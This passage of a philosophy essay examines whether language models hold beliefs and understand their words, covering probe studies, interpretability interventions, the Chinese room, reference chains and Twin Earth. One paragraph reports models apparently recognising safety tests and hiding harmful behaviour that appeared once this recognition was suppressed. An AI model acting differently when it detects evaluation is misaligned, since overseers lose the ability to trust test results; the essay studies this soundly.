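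So the Othello network has representations, and they help cause what it does. I would still hesitate to call them beliefs. Starzak and Newen expect a belief to combine with different desires, but the network uses its representations of the board only to predict legal moves. It can't try to win, try to lose or describe the position.

### Four standards for a belief

Language models work with many kinds of sentence, so it is natural to look for something inside them that marks a sentence as true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for deciding whether such a state resembles a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

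The first is accuracy. If the network has beliefs, many of them should be true on subjects its training covered well, because true beliefs would help explain its success. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did well by this standard on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". But none of their sentences contained the word "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing, even after some training on other negated sentences.

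The probes had evidently learned to detect something that accompanies truth in simple sentences but not in general. This is hard to prevent because researchers can only train a probe on settled facts, where the true statements are also the ones that are easy to check online and that most Westerners believe.

Coherence is the second standard. The state should give the same confidence to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and confidence in a sentence and in its negation should add up to one. Collin Burns and colleagues used a version of this standard to find probes without labeling which sentences were true, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes were also unreliable when sentences contained negations. Coherence by itself also proves little, because the sentences that would be true if Napoleon had won at Waterloo are coherent, and a probe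 that picked them out would meet the standard.

The third standard, uniformity, requires the network to mark truth in the same way whatever the subject. The evidence for this is mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true activations from false ones could differ even between plain and negated sentences about cities. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a later proposal by Bürger and colleagues that language models have two such directions, one that separates true sentences from false ones in general and another that is sensitive to whether a sentence is negated.

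This could cause a probe to misclassify sentences. Suppose the second component changes sign when a sentence contains "not", and the probe classifies a sentence as true if the sum of the two components is positive.

| Sentence | General component | Component that reverses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, without "not" | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| False, without "not" | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| True, with "not" | +1 | −1 | 0 |
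| False, with "not" | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Without negations, the probe is always right, and nothing in its training would favor the general component. It does no better than chance when there are negations. This may partly explain why the earlier probes failed, but not fully, since training on some negated sentences should have improved them more than it did. A probe that used only the first component would be right in all four rows. Friedman and Duede think that work by Marks and Tegmark, and by Bao and colleagues in 2025, deals with many of the problems that negation caused, but they see no consensus that language models have beliefs.

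However, we shouldn't put too much weight on uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that it is a pragmatic requirement that makes beliefs easier for researchers to find. A network that represented truth differently in geography and arithmetic might still track it in both. Accuracy is partly pragmatic too, because people can believe many falsehoods if that is all they have been taught.

The fourth standard, use, requires the network to use the state as a belief in producing its output. This standard matters most for the inner-cause view. Marks and Tegmark tested it by prompting a model to classify a statement as true or false and then pushing its activations along the supposed truth direction. Such interventions can change the classification, but the test is narrow. A person who stopped believing that umbrellas keep off the rain would leave her umbrella at home, as well as answering "false"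 in a quiz. According to Friedman and Duede, Goldstein and Levinstein regard the evidence on use as unclear.

### Turning a spider into an ant

Much broader evidence about use comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), Anthropic researchers who studied the company's own Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For every word in a model's vocabulary, they measured how a small change in the activations at a given layer would affect the model's tendency to produce that word, either at once or later. Averaging these effects over a thousand texts gave them a direction in the activations for each word. They use the name J-space for the part of the activations that a small number of these directions can account for.

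One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8". The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction was strongly active in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the activity along this direction with the activity along the direction for "ant", and changed nothing else, the model answered "6".

The researchers repeated the experiment with 50 prompts that each required an unspoken intermediate step. The exchange produced the expected answer in 54% of trials with the smallest model and 70% with each of the two larger ones. The model seems to have used the animal to work out the answer, because exchanging the animals worked best in earlier layers than those where exchanging the numbers worked best. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the direction for "spider" contains some of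 the direction for "8".

Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much of what an ordinary probe detects affects the model's answer. They built probes for the unspoken intermediates in 90 prompts and divided each probe's direction into a J-space part and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in only 28%, and in 6% if the researchers also prevented it from affecting the J-space. Most of what these probes detected therefore contributed little to the answer, so a philosopher who assumed that a successful probe had found an inner cause would often be looking at the wrong part of the activations.

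A model can also contain the same information during several tasks but use it in only some of them. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model tasks involving Spanish passages. The direction for "Spanish" was active in all of these tasks, and they replaced it with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language, and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

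Here a single state helps to cause several related answers, whereas Block's look-up machine had no such common cause. But when Gurnee and colleagues made the same exchange in prompts that asked different questions about one thing, such as a country's capital, language and continent, the expected answer came first in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. The exchange worked well for countries and badly for numbers.

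The model went on writing in Spanish, which shows that information can also guide a model without passing through this common state. If Rakoczy is right about isolated information in our own brains, perhaps we should say that a model *believes* the passage is in Spanish only when that information is available for many purposes. Anthropic has an interest in how people see its models, so independent checks are valuable. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes one by Nanda, who replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

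### From concepts to propositions

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows which concepts are active in a model but not how the model combines them. Even if "Priya", "nuts" and "allergic" are all active inside the chatbot, it might be representing that Priya is allergic to nuts, that she isn't, or that her sister is. Chalmers illustrates the danger with a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, which could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

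The Othello network avoids this problem because it has a separate direction for each combination of a square and what might be on it, so it never has to put "mine" and "E6" together. With 64 squares and three possibilities for each, 192 directions are enough. But a chatbot has to handle an unlimited range of new sentences, and it could hardly have a direction for every proposition in advance. It must combine concepts somehow, as Fodor's inner sentences do, and a theory of its beliefs would have to explain how.

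Finding the proposition wouldn't be enough to show belief either. Priya might ask, "Suppose I weren't allergic, what would you cook?" The chatbot would then have to represent her as not allergic while it planned the meal, and a probe could easily mistake this for a belief. Chalmers notes that the same proposition can be the object of a belief, a goal or a supposition, with very different results. He calls the project of explaining AI systems in terms of such propositional attitudes "propositional interpretability". He wants researchers to work towards "thought logging", which would record all of a system's most relevant propositional attitudes over time.

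He also expects that our ordinary categories may be too crude for AI systems and need refining, so he allows "generalized" attitudes, which include map-like representations and don't require a mind. Researchers could then proceed without first settling whether any machine has beliefs. But even a thermostat would have generalized attitudes, since on his account it can represent the temperature and have a goal. As with quasi-beliefs, we would still have to ask which of these states are beliefs.

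### Looking inside and watching from outside

Friedman and Duede doubt that looking inside a model will answer that question. They argue that the results are too fragile unless researchers tie them to how the system behaves in many different settings. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and merely accepting it. A cook who isn't sure whether a sauce contains nuts may treat it as if it does when he is feeding Priya, but eat it happily when he is alone. His belief should depend on the evidence, which is the same both times, but what he accepts changes with the stakes.

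A state of acceptance could be fairly accurate and coherent, occur across many topics and guide the output, so it might meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are far too coarse to distinguish it from belief. To tell the two apart, we would have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and see how the system responds. They suggest varying the system's instructions, the kind of request, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it still has.

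They borrow an analogy from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields, and scientists had carefully mapped how these fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. The scientists realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish and that prey produces much narrower ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

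This is a strong case for studying behaviour, but not for studying it instead of inner states. Friedman and Duede accept that work on inner mechanisms is worth doing, and claim only that it isn't the largest part of the explanation. Behaviour can also be fragile evidence. Gurnee and colleagues report that when they tested models for bad behaviour, directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" were sometimes active, as if the model had recognised the test. Suppressing these directions could bring out harmful behaviour that had not appeared before, so someone who watched only what the models did in the tests would have come to the wrong conclusion.

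The two kinds of evidence work best together, as in the experiment with Spanish passages, which changed one inner state and compared the effects across several tasks. Researchers could study acceptance in the same way. Suppose a chatbot calls a loaf nut-free when Priya is writing a story about a picnic, but warns her not to eat it when she is packing her lunch. If the state that carries information about the loaf stays the same and only the replies differ, that would be evidence for a stable belief. If the state changes with the stakes, acceptance would be a better description.

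### Active states and stored beliefs

Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, attitudes that are active at the moment would be in the activations, and lasting ones in the weights. Nearly all the experiments described here changed activations. When Gurnee and colleagues turned the spider into an ant, they made the model draw on what it had stored about ants, without altering what it had stored about spiders. So they found an active state with a definite causal role, but not the belief that spiders have eight legs. Their experiment also doesn't settle whether a network stores such beliefs as separate items, as Ramsey and colleagues thought common sense requires.

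By contrast, the only lasting record of Priya's allergy is the text of the conversation. A representationalist might say the model has no belief about the allergy, because nothing inside the network lasts from one reply to the next. That seems too strict, because the man who forgets everything within five minutes can still have beliefs.

On present evidence, language models have inner representations, and some of these not only carry information but also help to cause a range of related answers. This is a large part of what the inner-cause view requires of a belief. The evidence doesn't yet establish that these states represent whole propositions, or that the models believe those propositions instead of merely supposing or accepting them. To show that Priya's chatbot believes she is allergic, researchers would need to find a state that, when altered, makes the chatbot include walnuts in her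 salad, removes its warning about pesto and changes what an agent buys for her. They would also need to show that this state doesn't change when she asks the chatbot to imagine that she can eat anything.

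## Whether AI systems understand what they say

Suppose Priya's chatbot writes, "Shop-bought pesto often contains cashews, so check the label." People who argue about whether it understood this often have different claims in mind. One is that the sentence has a meaning, as it would in a cookery book. Another is that the chatbot means something by it, as Priya's sister would if she said it. A third is that the chatbot understands it, which would involve grasping what cashews have to do with Priya.

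Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A photocopy of a recipe has a meaning even though the photocopier means nothing by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, describe a woman, Sita, who overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window. She doesn't know whether the speaker meant an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If she passes the remark on, she means whatever the speaker meant, without fully understanding her own report.

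A chatbot's sentences might have meaning even if it means nothing by them and understands nothing. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, attribute roughly this view to Emma Borg, who thinks the sentences get their content from the linguistic community. Such a chatbot would still have the concept of a cashew nominally if our practice of reporting beliefs makes it correct to say that the chatbot thinks pesto contains cashews. People do say this sort of thing about chatbots, using the chatbots' own words, though nobody says it about a photocopier.

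### A room and an octopus

In 1980 Searle argued that running a computer program could never be enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English and piles of Chinese writing, which he can't read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to match the shapes with other shapes and passes those out, and they are excellent answers. He understands none of the conversation. Since a computer running a program does just what he does, Searle concluded that the computer wouldn't understand the conversation either.

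Block's machine only looks up its answers, but Searle meant his argument to cover any program, however sophisticated. The argument concerns understanding, so it leaves open whether the room's answers have a meaning, and the people outside can certainly read them.

Critics of Searle's Chinese room argument often reply that the man in the room is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. This answer isn't decisive, because his saying in English that he understands no Chinese doesn't settle whether the system inside him does. That system has no contact with the rest of his beliefs and desires. If somebody told him in Chinese that his coat was on fire, for example, he would produce a suitable reply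 but wouldn't take the coat off.

The burning coat also suggests that the room lacks any connection between the Chinese symbols and things like coats. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made this their main point in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It manages small talk well, but then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help her because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

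Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on expressions has no way to learn what speakers use them to communicate.

The octopus story underestimates what chatbots can say. They learn from the writing of millions of people, including writing about bears and sticks, so they can offer the islander some advice. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) explains how a system can learn more from text than which words occur together. Where a word occurs depends partly on what it means, so a system that models the source of these patterns may discover features of meaning that nobody labelled. In one early system, which represented words as vectors, the difference between "man" and "woman" had about the same direction and length as the difference between "king" and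 "queen". But these are still relations between words. An octopus that had learned from as much text might connect "bear" with "large" and "dangerous" without having anything that connects the word to the animal.

### Must a speaker intend something?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that a chatbot's sentences even have meaning. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't have these intentions.

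To support the first step, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in the window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a cricket bat. Everyone else can see this and assumes she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she said something false, in which case her intention determined what she said, not her listeners' interpretation. They extend the point to all words, because any set of sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and something about the speaker must determine which one she is using.

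The intentions need not be conscious. On their account, Sita has two concepts that she expresses with "bat", and she means the animal if her concept of the animal leads her to speak. This in effect requires an inner cause for meaning, as representationalists do for belief.

They give several reasons for thinking that language models lack such intentions. A model receives numbers that stand for tokens, and "bat" gets the same numbers whichever kind of bat the writer meant. Training rewards the model for predicting tokens, so if it has any implicit intentions, they are about tokens. The model also chooses its next token partly at random.

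The point about "bat" is true only where the text enters the network. As Grindrod explains, current models repeatedly update the numbers for each word to reflect the words around it, so the numbers for "bat" in a sentence about caves soon differ from those for "bat" in a sentence about cricket. The argument from training is also weak, because it makes the same leap that Cappelen and Dever criticised in the claim that ChatGPT is "just autocomplete". The experiment that swapped a spider for an ant suggests that a state with fairly specific content led to the model's original answer. This is at least part of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of an implicit intention.

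They could reply that a network's numbers, like marks on paper, can be interpreted in infinitely many ways. But so can the patterns of activity in Sita's brain. If her history with bats helps give those patterns content, we need to ask whether a model's history could do the same for the network's numbers.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why people can learn from a chatbot's sentences if, as they claim, the sentences mean nothing. They say that readers give the sentences an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot replies that a bat can, she assumes "bat" stands for the animal, because otherwise the reply would be irrelevant and false. This explains how she chooses an interpretation, but not why the sensible interpretation so often makes the chatbot's sentences true. If an ant had left the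 same sentences as trails in the sand, their truth would be an extraordinary coincidence.

### Joining a chain of use

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that a word's history can connect it to the world even if the speaker knows almost nothing about what it refers to. In their example, Luke, a logic student, has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts a friend that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

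The only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. But he has still said something false about Peano, rather than something true about Gödel. Following the philosopher Saul Kripke, Mandelkern and Linzen explain this by how the name reached Luke. He got it from a writer, who got it from other people, and so on back to Peano. If ants at a picnic happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it wouldn't be about Peano, because no such chain would link their trail to him.

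Suppose a language model trains on the sentence Luke read and produces the sentence he sent. A sceptic will say that the model received only shapes, which don't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these shapes have histories, which may settle what the shapes refer to whether or not the model has access to those histories. Luke doesn't know the history of the name "Peano" either. The question is then whether the model belongs to our linguistic community, as Luke does and the ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen admit they have no decisive argument that it does, but count its ability to talk with us as some evidence.

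If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument answers the objection that a model's words can't refer to things the model has never encountered. They leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything. The octopus could use the word "bear" to refer to bears without knowing what to do about one.

### Deferring or only repeating

Kripke himself held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to her pet aardvark, she isn't talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention must be very slight, perhaps just a general intention to belong to a linguistic community, and they see no clear argument that language models lack it.

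Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that such a general intention can't settle whether "bat" refers to an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They raise a similar problem for Cappelen and Dever's proposal that a system's word can refer to the main causal source of the information linked to that word in training. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score. If most of the information linked to that name in training came from articles about a famous boxer, then on this proposal the chatbot would be talking about the boxer.

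This is a good objection to looking only at the training text. But the chatbot also got the name from the bank's records or the customer himself, and this more recent chain leads to the right Muhammad. Later parts of the conversation might help too. Grindrod mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that events after someone says a word can partly determine what it refers to.

Other philosophers think Kripke required too much. According to Millière and Buckner, Steffen Koch argues that developers build models to continue existing patterns of use, and that this design can take the place of the intention Kripke required. Jessica Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a reference. Mina's counting makes this plausible. When she recites "one, two, three, four", her last word is surely the English word for the number four, although she can't yet give anyone four ducks. But if her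 word refers to the number even so, the fact that a speaker's words refer to things is little evidence that the speaker understands them.

Deferring to others about what a word applies to, as Burge's patient did with his doctor, also takes more than repeating the word. Suppose a chatbot says that Priya has arthritis in her thigh, and withdraws this when she explains that arthritis affects only joints. If it would have given way just as readily had she said that arthritis affects only ears, it was merely agreeing with her. To defer as the patient did, it would have to give more weight to people or books that are likely to know.

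Grindrod suggests that language models can use names without helping to sustain the practices behind them. He takes this idea from Gareth Evans, who distinguished the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Producers can recognise the person or thing named, and they add new information from their own dealings with it. Aristotle's friends were producers of the practice of using his name, and everybody alive today is only a consumer. Evans thought that consumers must intend to take part in the practice, but Grindrod considers a version without this condition. On that version, models count as full users of names because they have absorbed the information that people associate with those names.

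Grindrod adds that models are only ever consumers. A model might spread a falsehood about Aristotle, as an influential historian could, but it would not have got it from meeting him. This is a fair description of a system that learns from text alone, but it fits less well if a chatbot can examine photographs. If Priya's chatbot learned to recognise a stray cat in pictures of her garden and told her that the cat had hurt its paw, it would be contributing information about the cat from something close to observation.

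### A name that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine what they call bibliotechnism, the view that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and are tools for passing on what people have written, like libraries and photocopiers. On this view, a model's sentences have at most a derivative meaning, inherited from text that people wrote, which makes new names harder to explain.

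Models often produce sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald think these can also inherit their meaning from the training text. The words come from that text, and how the model arranges them depends on the text being intelligible, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. A program that picked words from the same text at random might also produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Its word "Shakespeare" would still refer to the poet, but in their view the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because the words came together by accident.

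Lederman and Mahowald then asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. Nobody in the training text had used that name for him, so ChatGPT can't have inherited the reference.

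The example is less clear than they suggest, because much of the description also fits Saint-Just, who belonged to the same committee and was executed on the same day. Their other example avoids this problem by having a model make a new picture out of typed characters, then name and describe its parts. Suppose it draws a boat and calls the left-hand sail "Zib". Neither the name nor the sail existed before, so no earlier use of "Zib" connects them.

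A bibliotechnist might say that the name refers because of somebody's intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- The people who rated the model's replies during training might have supplied the intention, but they expect that models without this training could do the task well enough.
- The developers might have intended all the model's words to refer, as the maker of a thermometer intends every reading to stand for a temperature. But another team might have built the same model just to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first team's model could name a sail.
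- The user might have intended the new name to refer to the sail, but the same request could have come from a program that strings words together at random.
- The reader might give the name its reference. They think this is the most promising answer, but it seems to let in too much. If a frog croaked only before wet nights and its croak sounded like "rain", people could learn about the weather from it, but the frog wouldn't be using an English word.

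These replies depend on the judgement that "Zib" would refer even in the odd cases. A bibliotechnist could instead say that the name refers when a person asks for it but not when a random program does.

Interpretationism offers a simpler solution. If we can best explain the model's behaviour by supposing that it intends to call the left-hand sail "Zib", then it does intend this, and it introduces the name just as a person would. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names provide some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, but this evidence is only as strong as our confidence that the names refer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that the names refer, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for a compromise on which most of a model's output has meaning but its new names don't.

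Someone who thinks intentions are inner causes would want to look inside the model as well. If a state that tracks the left-hand sail led the model to write "Zib", and altering that state made it use "Zib" for the other sail, there would be a good case that it meant the left-hand one. The model would then also be a producer in the practice of using "Zib", since it has dealt with the sail more directly than anybody else.

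### Twin Earth for language models

If a word's history helps to determine what it refers to, two identical models could mean different things by the same word. Suppose developers on Earth and Twin Earth start with identical networks and train them in exactly the same way on matching texts. The texts all date from before anyone knew the chemistry of water, since otherwise one set would mention H₂O and the other XYZ. The finished models will have the same parameters, and both may write "Water freezes in winter". They can also be exact duplicates, which Oscar and his twin can't quite be.

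*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) describes a similar case, with two physically identical beings that think and use language but have no senses. The one on Earth refers to H₂O and the one on Twin Earth to XYZ. According to the paper, there is no obvious reason why language models should differ, if they can refer at all. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) also denies that reference depends on how a symbol fits into a network's calculations. On this view, a probe for water would give the same readings in both models, and no experiment on their inner workings could reveal which liquid either was writing about.

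Methodological solipsists would say psychology should ignore this difference and classify the models by what they share. In Fodor's terms, their shared narrow content would be a function that takes the history of the training texts and gives H₂O for one history and XYZ for the other.

Yet the models seem to share less than Oscar and his twin, who have both drunk a clear liquid and washed in it. The models have only matching patterns of words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language, English*, with the grammar of English but very different meanings. They think a model trained on English* would end up with the same parameters as one trained on English. An externalist can accept this, since the Twin Earth case already involves identical models whose words refer to different things. But a child who grew up speaking English* would reach for different objects when she heard the same words,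 so her brain would end up different from an English-speaking child's.

It isn't clear, though, how much the meanings could differ. The two sets of texts would match only if the things that speakers of English* wrote about were related to one another in the same way as the things we write about.

Some philosophers think that a pattern of relations like this can give words their meaning. Millière and Buckner discuss a version by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who point out that "perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although there are no such machines for it to refer to. On this view, "water" could mean the same thing to both models. The view is most plausible for "and", as is Block's similar account of narrow content. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a simple electrical circuit can follow the same pattern as "and", switching on its output only when both inputs are on. Nobody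 thinks the circuit means anything. They say that such a pattern expresses *and* only if it connects things that can be true or false.

### Understanding by degrees

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) reject the idea that a model either understands or doesn't. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts or aspects are connected, and they look for such connections inside models.

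A model has conceptual understanding, the lowest of three proposed levels, when it connects different signs of the same thing. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a direction in its activations, that responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. The feature reached its highest values only for that bridge. When they fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what physical form it had, the model said that it was the bridge.

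Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature helps cause what the model says. But as with the Othello network, the intervention shows only that the feature can control the output, and it forced the feature far beyond its usual range.

At the next level, a model connects its concepts into facts and keeps track of how the facts change. Priya's chatbot would need to connect her with an allergy to nuts, and to revise this if she said a new test had come back negative. At the highest level, a model grasps a principle that unifies many facts. For example, a network that learns to add hours on a clock might store each answer separately, such as the answer to "five hours after nine o'clock", or it might find one procedure that gives every answer. Researchers have observed networks that seem only to memorise examples for a long time and then abruptly start to get new ones right. Their inner workings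 usually become simpler when this happens.

The same model can rely on memorised phrases for some replies and on general principles for others. Beckmann and Queloz therefore think we should ask which mechanisms produced a particular reply, rather than how much language models understand as a class. Priya's chatbot may have warned her about pesto only because recipes often contain that warning. She could test this by inventing a sauce and listing its ingredients, including a nut under an unfamiliar name. If the chatbot worked out that the sauce was unsafe for her and explained why, a memorised warning would not explain its reply.

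By these standards, the models on Earth and Twin Earth understand "water" equally well because they have the same inner organisation, even though their words may refer to different liquids. Some people will think a system that knows only how words are connected can't fully understand any of them, but full understanding is a demanding standard. A woman who had read everything about cashews but never seen one would understand the chatbot's warning well enough to check the label, though she might still take a cashew from an unlabelled bowl without recognising it.
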